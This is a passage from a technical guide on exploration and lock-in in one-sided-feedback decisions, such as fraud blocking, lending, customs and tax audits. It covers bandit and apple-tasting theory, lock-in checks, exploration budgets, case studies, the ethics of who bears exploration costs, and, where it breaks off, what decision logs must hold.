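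Slivkins and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of possible reward functions, a greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically if there is no decoy. If there is a decoy, the rule has a positive probability of getting stuck forever after a warm-up of one sample per action. That probability can be tiny, so the theorem doesn't show how often lock-in happens in practice. The theorem also assumes that rewards vary randomly in a smoother way than a payment's +$20 or -$200, and that a reward is visible after every action. Blocking a payment meets the second assumption only because its reward is defined as zero.

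The worked case estimates each segment separately, whereas most fraud models share information between segments. Sharing helps only to the extent that the segments have features in common. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, studied a greedy learner under one-sided feedback. In their example, a tenth of cases belong to a subgroup that is slightly worth accepting and whose features don't overlap with anyone else's. Even if the learner starts with a random sample of all cases, it has a constant chance of underestimating the subgroup and never accepting it again, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of cases.

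The financial implications are limited because the proof requires the subgroup's true value to be only "slightly" away from the cutoff, within a margin that shrinks as the starting sample grows. With 100 starting payments from the subgroup, the margin for the illustrative processor would be roughly $6 a payment.

### Rules that never accept what they once rejected

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied what happens when an organisation repeatedly retrains on the cases it accepted. They call an update non-exploring if the new rule accepts nobody the old rule rejected. If the first rule is stricter than the best one and every update is non-exploring, the system never reaches the best rule, however much data it collects. If each update is non-exploring only with high probability, the chance of having reached the best rule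 by a given round is at most the sum of the small probabilities that each update up to then was exploring.

This follows almost directly from the definition, but it is less clear whether ordinary training behaves that way. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it does when a method changes only in response to errors on its training data and those errors have reached zero. Fraud models rarely reach zero training error. A model fitted to approved payments may also extrapolate beyond the threshold and loosen it, rightly or wrongly.

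Their lending simulation doesn't depend on that assumption. A hypothetical bank has credit scores from 300 to 820 and wants to lend to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It begins with a fixed cutoff, fits a logistic regression to the loans it makes, and then lends to everyone the model rates above 70%. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the final rule was practically useless, even with 10,000 scores drawn each time. With more lenient starting cutoffs, the final rule could come close to the best possible. A high cutoff still left plenty of data, but those data were little help in finding the score where the chance of repayment falls to 70%. Valdrighi and colleagues derive a worst case for the same practice, in which one round of retraining on accepted cases produces a model as far from the full-data model as the permitted range of models allows.

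As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every kind of case some chance of acceptance. They proved that data from such a policy are enough to learn a rule as close to the best one as desired. The chance can be small, and the selection needn't be random, since accepting every hundredth case that would otherwise be rejected would also work. One version, which would suit a payment processor, always accepts the cases that look good and accepts the others with a probability that falls as they look worse.

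Kilbertus and colleagues also tested these policies on records of criminal defendants in Florida, where the decision was whether to release someone and the outcome was rearrest within two years. The ordinary threshold rule did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring policies had the higher average result, even counting the early rounds. The researchers treated these records as the full truth, although they acknowledge that these probably suffer from selective labels too.

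### Choosing which insurance claims to investigate

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies how an insurer chooses which claims to investigate. In the model, each claim has several numerical characteristics, and a logit formula turns a weighted sum of them into a probability of fraud. The insurer starts with a belief about the weights, picks a claim to investigate, and updates the belief with the result. A selection rule is "consistent" if the belief eventually settles on the true weights.

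The study compared two rules for choosing which claim to investigate. The most-likely rule always picks the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, as insurers commonly do. The randomised rule picks a claim at random, with each claim's chance of being picked proportional to its predicted probability of fraud.

In the main simulation, claims had two characteristics between 0 and 1, each with a true weight of 1. The insurer's starting belief was centred on weights of 2 and 1. Each rule was run 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The most-likely rule always chose a claim with both characteristics at their maximum, and its estimates settled on the wrong weights, while the randomised rule chose varied claims and its estimates settled on the true weights.

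Investigating a claim with both characteristics at 1 provides information only about the sum of the two weights. The investigations corrected the estimated sum from 3 to 2, but the first weight's estimate stayed 1 higher than the second's, as it was at the start, so the estimates had to end near 1.5 and 0.5. The insurer would then rate a claim with characteristics 0.9 and 0.2 above one with 0.3 and 1.0, although the second is more likely to be fraudulent.

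This mistake does no harm as long as claims of the top kind keep coming. Those claims are the most likely to be fraudulent in this simulation, so the most-likely rule makes the best choice every time despite its wrong weights. It does harm when the insurer has to rank other claims, for instance because it can investigate 50 a day and only ten are of the top kind. The simulation therefore shows that a greedy rule can fail to learn, but it doesn't measure how much fraud an insurer would miss.

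Randomising also has a drawback. If one claim has a predicted probability of 40% and 99 others have 1% each, the randomised rule investigates the 40% claim only 29% of the time.

Only part of the paper's argument is proved:

| Status | Result |
|---|---|
| Proved | If selection depends only on past observations, the insurer can update its belief, or fit the model by maximum likelihood, with the same formulas as if it had picked claims at random |
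| Proved | A rule is consistent if the full record of investigations is enough to recover the true weights |
| Conjectured | A rule is consistent if the average of xx' over the investigated claims settles on a fixed, invertible matrix, where x is a claim's list of characteristics |
| Only simulated | The most-likely rule's wrong limit, the randomised rule's success, and the comparison with Thompson sampling |

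In the first result, the formulas are the same, but the data may still vary too little to identify the weights, as happened with the most-likely rule.

In the comparison with Thompson sampling, claims had one characteristic, and the probability of fraud fell from 50% at one end of its range to about 0.25% at the other. After 1,000 investigations, the randomised rule had learned the probabilities across the whole range, while Thompson sampling had learned only the high ones. Most of this difference may arise because the randomised rule used one model for all claims. It was given the correct formula and had to learn a single weight, whereas Thompson sampling had to learn 50 separate fraud rates from an average of 20 investigations each. Thompson sampling also investigates few low-risk claims by design, which is a fault only if the insurer wants to know their exact fraud rates.

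### The case for greedy rules

There is good reason to think greedy rules are often good enough. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two actions and linear rewards, a greedy rule can achieve regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, the best possible rate. The main condition is covariate diversity, which requires that for any flat boundary through the origin, the cases on each side vary in every direction. The rule then keeps choosing each action for a varied set of cases, whatever the current estimates are, so it learns about both actions without deliberate exploration.

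This argument can still hold even though the processor sees no outcome after a block, because it only has to learn the value of approving. Covariate diversity would guarantee a steady supply of varied approvals.

Payment data don't satisfy the condition. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes models with an intercept, the constant term that sets a baseline. Fraud models normally have one, and if the estimated baseline is bad enough, the processor blocks everything and learns nothing more. A separate weight for each segment causes the same problem on a smaller scale. If the weight is bad enough, approvals in that segment end however varied the other payments are, as in the 26 blocked segments.

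The argument is much stronger for features that all segments share, such as the amount or the time of day. The illustrative processor approves 98% of its payments, so its approved payments include plenty of variety in those features. The danger is greatest for features that occur mostly among blocked payments.

Greedy rules also do well in experiments. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested several algorithms on more than 500 classification datasets, showing each algorithm only the loss from the action it chose. The best overall was RegCB, a family of methods that includes LinUCB as a special case, and the greedy rule was a close second. On the 330 datasets not used for tuning, the greedy rule did significantly better than epsilon-greedy on 54 more datasets than it did significantly worse. By the same count, it trailed RegCB by only 7 datasets, although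 the gap grew to 64 with losses coded as 0 and 1 instead of -1 and 0.

These datasets are easier for a greedy rule than payment blocking is. A wrong choice always produced a visible loss, which pushed the algorithm towards another action. In 404 of the datasets there were only two possible answers, so the result of one revealed the result of the other. In payment blocking, by contrast, a processor that blocks a good segment sees no loss. Bietti and colleagues also note that their data did not change over time, and that a greedy rule's records are poorly suited to evaluating other policies.

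An older spam-filtering experiment by Sculley, which Jiang and colleagues cite, is closer to one-sided feedback. A simple greedy filter did better than a method that randomly accepts some messages it would otherwise reject, so careless exploration can evidently do more harm than the lock-in it prevents.

### Checks that reveal lock-in

A processor can look for lock-in without approving any extra payments. It can start by listing the segments that still receive payment attempts but have no recent approvals. Approvals are a better signal than outcomes because chargebacks from old approvals keep arriving for months after a block begins. For each listed segment, the processor should check how much evidence supports the block.

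| Segment | Payments last month | Approved | Outcomes behind the estimate | Frauds among them | Plausible fraud rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 1% to 32% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 30 | 10% to 21% |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 3% to 8% |

Segment A is probably locked in. The 9.1% threshold lies well inside its interval, and if the true value is at the low end, the block is costing about $17,000 a month. Ranking blocked segments by this figure shows which are most worth re-examining. The evidence against segment B is much stronger but could be out of date, so the list should also include the date of each segment's most recent approval.

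Segments that staff define in advance can miss a locked-in group, such as new customers who make large payments at night. Bastani and colleagues offer a more general test in their Greedy-First algorithm, which starts with a greedy rule and switches to deliberate exploration if that rule fails the test. The test uses nearly the same matrix as LinUCB, the sum of xx' over all cases that received a given action. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix measures the evidence in the direction where the data vary least. For the most-likely rule in the claims simulation, this eigenvalue would still be zero after 1,000 investigations, because no investigation helped distinguish the two weights.

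The test fails when this eigenvalue drops below λ₀t/4, where t is the number of cases so far and λ₀ is the rate at which evidence should build up. If the features only show which of the 100 segments a payment belongs to, the eigenvalue is the number of approvals in the least-approved segment, and λ₀ is about 1%. If the processor blocked a segment after 20 approvals, the test would fail once the total passed 8,000 payments, which takes less than three days. The processor needs to calculate the eigenvalue from approved payments only. It should also put the features on a common scale and use a recent window of payments, so that old approvals don't hide a new gap.

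Another check follows from Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of a non-exploring update. After each retraining, the processor can run the new rule on the payments it blocked, because it still has their features. If several updates in a row would release none of them, the system may only be able to tighten its rule.

The most direct check is to introduce a mistake deliberately. In a simulation, the processor can take a segment with a long record of good payments, set the estimated fraud rate to 15% in a copy of the algorithm, and feed it outcomes only for the payments it approves. The processor then counts how many payments go by before the algorithm starts approving again, which a purely greedy rule never does. Repeating the test with a false estimate of 3% in a segment with high fraud shows how quickly the algorithm corrects the opposite mistake. Both tests should delay the outcomes by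 60 days.

A failed check doesn't prove that a block is wrong. Greedy-First, for example, always starts exploring if one action is inferior in every case, even though the greedy rule is right to avoid that action. The processor can't tell whether segment A is good or bad until it approves some of the segment's payments or sends them to a reliable reviewer.

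## Setting the exploration budget

An exploration budget is the amount of money an organisation is prepared to lose on decisions it makes in order to learn. How much the example payment processor learns from this budget depends heavily on which payments it approves.

### What it costs to approve blocked payments

Suppose the processor approves a random 5% of the 20,000 payments it would otherwise block each month. Of these 1,000 payments, 600 are fraudulent and cost $120,000. The other 400 are good and bring in $8,000. The net cost is $112,000 a month, or $112 per payment.

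In return, the processor gets an unbiased estimate of how many good payments it blocks. If 400 of the 1,000 payments prove good, the true share of good payments among those blocked is probably between 37% and 43%, or 7,400 to 8,600 a month. A sample a quarter of the size would cost $28,000 but double the margin of error. Stripe runs this kind of random test on a small share of the payments its software would otherwise block.

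The processor could instead approve 1,000 payments just above the threshold, where 12% are fraudulent. The 120 frauds cost $24,000 and the 880 good payments earn $17,600, so the test costs only $6,400. It shows whether the threshold should move slightly, but it doesn't measure mistakes among payments with higher scores.

In general, approving a payment with fraud probability p costs 220p - 20 dollars more than blocking it. A budget of $10,000 therefore pays for very different samples:

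| Fraud rate in the group tested | Net cost per approval | Approvals for $10,000 | Margin of error on the fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $6.40 | 1,562 | 1.6 points |
| 30% | $46 | 217 | 6 points |
| 60% | $112 | 89 | 10 points |
| 90% | $178 | 56 | 8 points |

Payments scored at 90% would be worth approving only if their true fraud rate were below 9.1%. A couple of dozen approvals would reveal an error that large, so the wide margins at high scores matter less than they seem to. Finding a segment worth approving hidden among mostly fraudulent payments is harder.

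Suppose the 20,000 blocked payments come from 20 segments of equal size. Five have a fraud rate of 5% and the other 15 about 78%. The processor approves ten payments from each segment, at a total cost of about $22,400. If it unblocks every segment with fewer than four frauds, it will misjudge a given segment about once in a thousand tests. Unblocking the five good segments is worth $45,000 a month, so the test pays for itself within weeks of the results. Judging a segment with a fraud rate near 9% would take hundreds of outcomes, but a mistake there costs much less.

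Taking a fixed number of payments from each segment matters most when segments differ in size. In most months, a random 1% sample would include no payments from a segment with 50 payments a month.

Reviewers can make exploration even cheaper. Having them check 1,000 random blocked payments at $5 each would cost $5,000 and, if they made no mistakes, would release good payments worth $8,000. In practice, reviewers do make mistakes, and when they cannot judge a payment, the only way to learn the outcome is to approve it.

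### The theory of apple tasting

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback under the name "apple tasting", after a model in *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

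Their general method starts with an ordinary learning algorithm, which expects to see every outcome. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the method randomly turns some of that algorithm's rejections into acceptances, with a probability that falls over time. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the guarantee. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong rejections, the converted one makes at most

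M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

mistakes on average over T cases.

A trade-off explains the square root. Suppose the learner tastes a random fraction q of the apples it would otherwise discard. This adds at most qT tastings. The learner also makes about 1/q wrong rejections before a random tasting exposes the error, whereas the ordinary algorithm would be corrected after one. The extra tastings and wrong rejections add up to about qT + M₋/q, which is smallest when q = √(M₋/T).

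With a million cases, 50 wrong acceptances and 25 wrong rejections, the best exploration rate q is 0.5%. The learner tastes up to 5,000 extra apples and makes about 5,000 wrong rejections before it has corrected all its errors, so the bound is 10,050 mistakes, or about 1% of cases. With 100 million cases, the best q falls to 0.05% and the bound falls to about 0.1% of cases. An organisation with more cases ahead of it can therefore explore a smaller share of them, as long as the cases do not drift.

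The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a random approval costs $112 and an unnoticed wrong block costs $20, the same trade-off gives a best q about 0.42 times the formula's value.

How much a learner needs to explore also depends on what it is looking for. Raman and colleagues compare two situations with infinitely many kinds of apple. If exactly one kind is rotten, the learner can accept every apple until it tastes that kind, so it makes only one mistake. If exactly one kind is good, the learner must keep tasting apples that are probably rotten, and its mistakes grow with √T. For the same reason, a payment processor finds a bad segment among good ones more easily than a good segment among bad ones.

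These results assume that some rule in the set is always right. No fraud rule is always right, because identical-looking payments can turn out differently. Raman and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the best achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T). T is the number of cases, and L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner that sees every outcome when some rule is always right. With L at 10 and a million cases, the range runs from about 1,100 to 35,000 extra mistakes. That range is too wide to set a budget by, although regret still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

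*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) links this theory to the bandits described earlier. With a logistic model, apple tasting is a contextual bandit with two actions, one of which always gives zero reward, as blocking does in the illustration. Researchers are still developing practical algorithms. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss*, a 2026 conference paper, presents one that uses confidence bounds and another that, like SquareCB, needs only a model that predicts outcomes.

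Exploration can also favor uncertain cases instead of choosing cases at random. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm accepts a case when its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff, much as LinUCB does. They compared its guarantee with that of a learner that accepts an initial batch and then fixes its rule. Under these guarantees, cutting the average loss per case to a tenth takes about 100 times as many cases with the adaptive algorithm and about 1,000 times as many with the fixed rule.

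### Choosing which cases to test first

In the usual apple tasting model, an opponent decides which case comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026), Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami let the learner see all the cases and choose their order. Their example is a company that reads every job application before deciding whom to interview. An insurer with a month's claims on file can also choose the order, but a payment processor must decide on each payment as it arrives.

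Suppose every claim above some unknown score is fraudulent and every claim below it is honest. If the insurer chooses the order, it can investigate claims from the highest score down and stop at the first honest one, which is its only mistake. If an opponent chose the order and scores could take any value, it could keep presenting claims with scores the insurer could not yet classify, and the insurer's mistakes would grow in proportion to the number of claims.

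Devale and colleagues proved that when some rule is always right, the number of mistakes over n cases must either stay fixed, grow no faster than log n, grow roughly with √n, or grow in proportion to n. When outcomes are noisy, as they are in fraud detection, only the last two are possible. Choosing the order of the cases can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable, but it can't bring the growth below √n when outcomes are noisy.

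### When to stop testing a segment

Wei worked out the best policy for one group of identical cases with an unknown success rate. After n outcomes, of which a share s were successes, the value of the group is

V(n, s) = max{s - c + γ[s × V(after a success) + (1 - s) × V(after a failure)], 0},

where c is the success rate needed to break even and γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The first part, s - c, is the expected profit or loss on the next case. The part in square brackets is the value of being able to decide again with one more outcome. If the total is negative the organisation should stop, which is worth zero.

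Segment A from the lock-in checks had two frauds in 20 outcomes. At an estimated fraud rate of 10%, each approval loses $2 on average. But if the processor approves another 20 payments, Wei's model of the uncertainty gives a 23% chance that all of them are good. That would lower the estimate to 5% and make later approvals worth $9 each. The model gives a 25% chance of exactly one fraud, which would lower the estimate to 7.5% and make later approvals worth $3.50 each. With two or more frauds, the processor would again stop approving payments in this segment.

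On average, the test loses $40 and makes each later payment worth about $2.95. It pays for itself if the segment will bring at least 14 more payments, and segment A brings 1,000 a month. If the 10% estimate came from 2,000 outcomes instead of 20, another 20 would barely change it and the test would not be worthwhile. This is why Wei's optimal policy is lenient at first and gets stricter as outcomes accumulate.

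Even a perfectly calculated budget leaves some lock-in, because after a run of bad luck the discounted future profits may not justify further tests. Wei found that an organisation seeking the highest long-run average profit, with no discounting, should instead always keep some probability of accepting, because the cost of learning becomes negligible when averaged over an unlimited future. Both results assume that the success rate never changes. If it does change, the processor has a reason to retest a segment even if it was right to stop.

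### Tests on card payments

*Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* (Soemers, Brys and colleagues, 2018) uses a bandit to choose which card transactions human experts should investigate. The algorithm first groups transactions with similar expected rewards, where the reward is the transaction amount if it is fraudulent and zero if not. It then applies a version of Thompson sampling that keeps many models, updates each one on a random half of the outcomes, and uses a randomly chosen model to pick the next transaction. The models' predictions differ most where there are few outcomes, and these differences produce the exploration.

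The researchers replayed 48 hours of real transactions, the same 284,807 payments that Probabl used, and allowed one investigation every 800 seconds, or about 200 in all. By the end, 67% of the transactions that the bandit picked were fraudulent, as were 72% of those picked by a version that also learned from transactions without known outcomes. The share was 46% for a random forest and 38% for XGBoost, both standard methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.5% for random choice. The bandit did no better than the standard models at first but outperformed them later.

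The study also included 125 simulated scenarios in which fraudsters adapted. Whenever the system caught a fraudster, the simulator added a new one, while fraudsters the system missed carried on. In these scenarios, 39% of the bandit's picks were fraudulent, compared with 8% for XGBoost and 5% for the random forest.

It is unclear how much of this advantage came from exploration, because the bandit also updated after every investigation, while the standard models were fitted in advance. The comparison did not include a greedy model that updated just as often.

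Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, did include such a model, and exploration gave it no advantage. They used the same card data and two other datasets with rare anomalies. Some methods used their first 100 queries on the cases expected to improve the model most, before selecting likely frauds. These methods trailed from the start until every fraud had been found. Always picking the most suspicious case worked as well as any of the more complicated methods. But the researchers treated each dataset as a fixed pool, so early exploration had no drift to reveal.

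### Tests on customs inspections

The customs evidence is better on this point, because it covers several years and includes a greedy model that keeps retraining. Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, used between 0.4 and 4.2 million import declarations from each of four African countries. Customs officers had inspected nearly everything, so the data include outcomes for goods that a selective system would have let through. The researchers simulated a selective system that inspected 10% of imports, or 2% in country M, and learned only from those inspections. XGBoost chose some of the imports to inspect, and the rest were chosen at random.

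The best share of inspections to choose at random was 20% in country C, 10% in country T, and zero in countries M and N. The table shows results for the last six months of the simulation. Precision is the share of inspections that found fraud, divided by the highest share any selection could have reached.

| Country | Best random share | Greedy precision | Precision with the best share | ADAPT precision | Precision when all inspections are random |
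|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 26% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| T | 10% | 10% | 45% | 39% | 10% |
| M | 0% | 96% | 96% | 87% | 2% |
| N | 0% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 10% |

In country T, the greedy system ended up no better than random inspection. Choosing one inspection in ten at random kept precision more than four times as high. In country C, the greedy system was ahead until 2018 and still had slightly higher precision over the whole period, so a trial of a year or two would have led to the wrong conclusion.

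The researchers' method, ADAPT, sets the exploration share automatically. It measures how much incoming declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It considers only exploration shares within 0.25 of that score, and a bandit algorithm chooses among them according to the precision each has achieved. In country T, ADAPT secured 13% of the available revenue from importers that had not appeared before, compared with 1% for the greedy system.

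ADAPT lowers precision where exploration is unnecessary, as in country M, where precision fell by nine points. The drift score is an imperfect guide to whether exploration will help, since it settled at around 0.2 in both country C, where exploration helped, and country N, where it did not. An agency with past records like these can run the same simulation before it sets a budget, but an agency that has only ever inspected suspicious goods cannot, because it lacks the outcomes for the rest.

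### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept exploration separate from enforcement. Its National Research Program audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, checking them almost line by line. The agency uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between tax owed and tax paid) and to fit a model that helps choose returns for ordinary audits.

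In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small stand-in for the taxpayer population. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. For the first two years, it chose at random. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsamples.

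Adaptive Bin Sampling sorts tax returns into bins by predicted risk and draws more from the riskier bins. It records each return's probability of selection and weights the audit result by the inverse, so a return with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times. This removes the bias that comes from auditing mainly suspicious returns.

| Method | Tax found over the period | Bias in the average adjustment | Typical random error | Audits that found less than $200 |
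|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Bonus for uncertainty | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first four methods found similar amounts of revenue, and the differences are within the margin of error, so exploration brought no detectable gain in revenue here. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the greedy rule picked up enough variety by accident, from its own errors and from changes in the population, and they warn that this might not hold with a larger population and budget.

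Exploration reduced bias in the estimate of average underpayment, which matters to an agency that must report that figure. The greedy system's estimate was wrong by 16%. Adaptive Bin Sampling nearly eliminated this bias but raised about 5% less revenue. Its estimates varied twice as much from sample to sample as those from fully random audits, so an agency that needs a precise figure every year would still want a separate random sample or a larger budget.

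### The Ant Group deployment

These studies replayed old records, but the payments company Ant Group has explored on live merchants. *Adaptive Merchant-Centric Risk Control*, a 2025 conference paper by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes a system that manages about 16,000 merchants a day, deciding which restrictions to place on a merchant's payments and for how long. Staff sorted merchants into six groups by risk and gave each group a list of three to ten permitted actions. In the paper's example, the lists for lower-risk groups include the option of no restriction, and the highest-risk group faces 14 to 30 days of the most stringent kind.

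For each action, a model based on LinUCB estimates the probability that a risk event will occur and that the merchant will complain. The designers assigned 30% of merchants to an exploration mode, in which the system picked an action at random from the group's list instead of using LinUCB's bonus to decide what to explore. They trained the models on the results every day from January 10 to May 10, 2024.

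The other merchants received optimised decisions. About 20% were in a risk mode, which minimised risk events while keeping predicted complaints no higher than under the manual strategies. About 50% were in an experience mode, which minimised complaints without allowing more risk. To balance the two aims, the system gave complaints a weight and chose the action with the lowest sum of predicted risk and weighted complaints.

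For one month, Ant Group split its merchants evenly between the new system and the existing manual strategies. Liu and colleagues also compared several other ways of using the estimates.

| Strategy | Average risk probability | Average complaint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Risk mode | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Experience mode | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Minimise risk only | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Minimise complaints only | 0.58 | 0.02 |
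| Standard multi-objective method | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Risk mode cut risk by 23% without increasing complaints, and experience mode cut complaints by 55% without increasing risk. These are large improvements, but the comparison leaves out the 30% of merchants in exploration mode, who received random restrictions. Their outcomes are part of the system's overall effect, but the paper does not report them. Across the whole deployment, the paper reports that risk exposure fell by 33% and complaints by 69%, but it gives no comparison group for those figures.

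At first, the system's risk mode failed to control risk and favored lenient actions. The team traced this to the exploration data, which contained too many weak restrictions and led the model to overestimate how well they worked. Even choosing actions at random can produce this imbalance if most of the actions on a group's list are mild.

To correct the imbalance in the model's decisions, Ant Group temporarily moved more merchants into exploration mode. The extra data covered a wider range of actions, and the decisions became more balanced. Ant Group might have needed less exploration if it had sampled the strict actions more often and recorded the sampling probabilities, since a larger sample with the same mix still contains mostly mild actions. Anyone who explores should count outcomes separately for each action, because a large total can still include too few outcomes for the actions that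 matter.

Feedback at Ant Group took from days to a month to arrive, and the designers adjusted the model's learning rate for the delay. The paper describes this adjustment inconsistently. The weight given to feedback shrinks with delay in the text but grows with delay in the step-by-step algorithm, whose later steps never use it. At the published setting, feedback after 30 days would count about 26% less under the text's version and 35% more under the algorithm's. The choice could affect safety because, if serious incidents surface later than other outcomes, giving late feedback less weight makes lenient actions look safer than they are.

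Ant Group now reviews risk and complaint rates over 30-day cycles and changes the mix of modes accordingly. It puts more merchants in risk mode during shopping holidays and explores more in quiet periods. This limits losses when fraud is most intense, but leaves the model with the least random data about the busiest days.

### Who bears the cost

So far the budget has included only the processor's money. Each of the 600 frauds the processor lets through in the 5% test also has a victim, who must notice the charge, dispute it and replace the card. In practice, the merchant often pays for a chargeback too. The 400 honest customers in the test benefit, since their payments would otherwise have failed.

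When a system explores by investigating people, those people bear the burden. A random tax audit takes an honest person's time and may require them to pay an accountant, while the benefit goes to the public. At Ant Group, a merchant in exploration mode could receive a restriction that neither the staff nor the model would have chosen.

| Decision | Who is explored on | How it affects them | Who else bears a cost |
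|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a blocked payment | The customer, honest or not | The payment goes through | Cardholders and merchants, if it is fraud |
| Lend to a rejected applicant | The applicant | They get the loan, but may default | The lender |
| Investigate an unsuspicious claim or tax return | The claimant or taxpayer | Time, expense and worry | The agency, in staff time |
| Restrict a merchant at random | The merchant | Lost sales, or less restriction than usual | Customers, if the restriction is too weak |

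One objection is that exploration uses people without their consent to gather information for someone else's benefit. Asking for consent would often bias the results, because those who agreed would differ from those who refused. The usual reply is that a fixed threshold also harms people who never agreed to it. If the illustrative processor does not explore, it keeps refusing thousands of good customers a month and never finds out which ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that the resulting errors can fall mainly on minority groups. This reply is strong when exploration can correct a mistake that affects people like those being tested, but much weaker for an honest taxpayer, who gains little from the audit.

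Another objection is that the processor knowingly lets crimes happen. It already does this to some extent by approving payments with up to a 9.1% chance of fraud. But a payment just below the threshold is probably good, whereas most payments in the random 5% test are fraudulent. The processor should be able to say how it will use the result. If no plausible result would change any decision, it has no good reason to expose the victims to the loss.

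Random selection can also seem unfair because it ignores what people have done. Legal critics have made this complaint about the IRS's research audits, which burden compliant taxpayers and miss areas of known evasion. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53% of random audits found less than $200, compared with about 37% of targeted ones. An audit that finds nothing may also make the taxpayer less willing to comply later. But random selection spreads the burden without prejudice, and it is the only source of evidence about people the model has always rated safe.

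Exploration that is not random can fall more heavily on some groups than others, even when it looks even-handed. In the tax study, the method with a bonus for uncertainty audited more high earners than the greedy rule did but found no more tax. Its predictions varied more at high incomes, and the algorithm treated that noise as uncertainty that more audits could reduce. In another system, the most unpredictable group might be new immigrants or small businesses. An organisation should therefore check who receives its exploratory decisions.

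The accounting can also omit losses to people other than the processor. Wei notes that the cost of a rejection to the person rejected is unknowable because no outcome follows, and his model sets it to zero. The illustration's $20 covers only the processor's losses. If a failed payment also costs an honest customer $30 in trouble, the 400 good approvals are worth $20,000 instead of $8,000. If each fraud costs a victim another $50, the 600 frauds cost $150,000. The net cost to everyone is then $130,000, more than the cost to the processor alone.

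### Caps, exemptions and compensation

The simplest way to cap the total harm is a monthly limit on losses, but delayed outcomes make this easy to get wrong. If the processor counts a loss only when the chargeback arrives, a $10,000 limit does nothing for two months, and by then the 5% test has committed the processor to about $224,000. The processor should charge each approval to the budget on the day it approves the transaction. A $10,000 budget allows 89 random approvals at the average net cost of $112, or 50 at the full $200.

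The processor can also cap the size of the payments it explores. If a cap lowered the average fraud loss from $200 to $50 and the average gain from $20 to $5, the 5% test would cost $28,000 for the same number of payments. But the processor would learn nothing about large payments, where a wrong decision costs the most. For audits and restrictions, a limit per person, such as one random audit in ten years, is more useful.

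An exemption rules out exploration where the harm would be grave or hard to reverse. A court should not release a defendant it considers dangerous in order to improve a model, and a bank should not approve a transfer that looks likely to empty a pensioner's account. Exemptions can also save money. Suppose the riskiest 5,000 blocked payments have a 90% fraud rate, which leaves a 50% rate among the other 15,000. Exempting the riskiest 5,000 cuts the cost of a 5% test from $112,000 to $67,500, and the test still samples from a group that contains 94% of the good payments the processor blocks.

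If a group is exempt from exploration, the system can misjudge it forever. Kilbertus and colleagues' guarantee requires every kind of case to have some chance of acceptance. The processor should therefore keep exemptions narrow and record that it has not tested its decisions about exempt cases. It can check those decisions in other ways, such as asking a reviewer or calling the cardholder.

Compensating people harmed by exploration makes the organisation that wants the information pay for it. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2008 law article by Lawsky on compensating audited taxpayers. If the IRS paid $500 to everyone whose research audit found less than $200, about 8,000 people would qualify each year, costing $4 million. That is very little compared with the estimated tax gap of $441 billion. A payment processor could refund victims immediately, without making them go through a dispute.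 However, money does not make up for every kind of harm, and an organisation that can compensate people may explore more than it needs to.

A sensible plan for the illustrative processor would begin with the exemptions, then approve about ten payments from each remaining blocked segment. The processor would refund the victims of any fraud it let through and wait two months for the outcomes before deciding which segments deserve a larger test. An agency that explores by investigating people should start with the limit per person, use the least intrusive check that can establish the truth, and compensate those who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

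## Logging, evaluating and retraining on the system's own decisions

A random approval is worth its cost only if the processor can later work out how many other payments it represents. That depends on what data the software recorded at the time of the decision, because much of it cannot be reconstructed later.

### What each record must hold

| Field | What the processor cannot do without it |
|---|---|
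| Features as they stood at the decision | Run a new model on the payment. A count such as "declines on this card today" will have changed by the time anyone retrains |
| Available actions | Distinguish an action the system passed over from one it was not allowed to take |
| Action taken, and the action the model preferred | Distinguish a random approval or a staff override from an ordinary approval |
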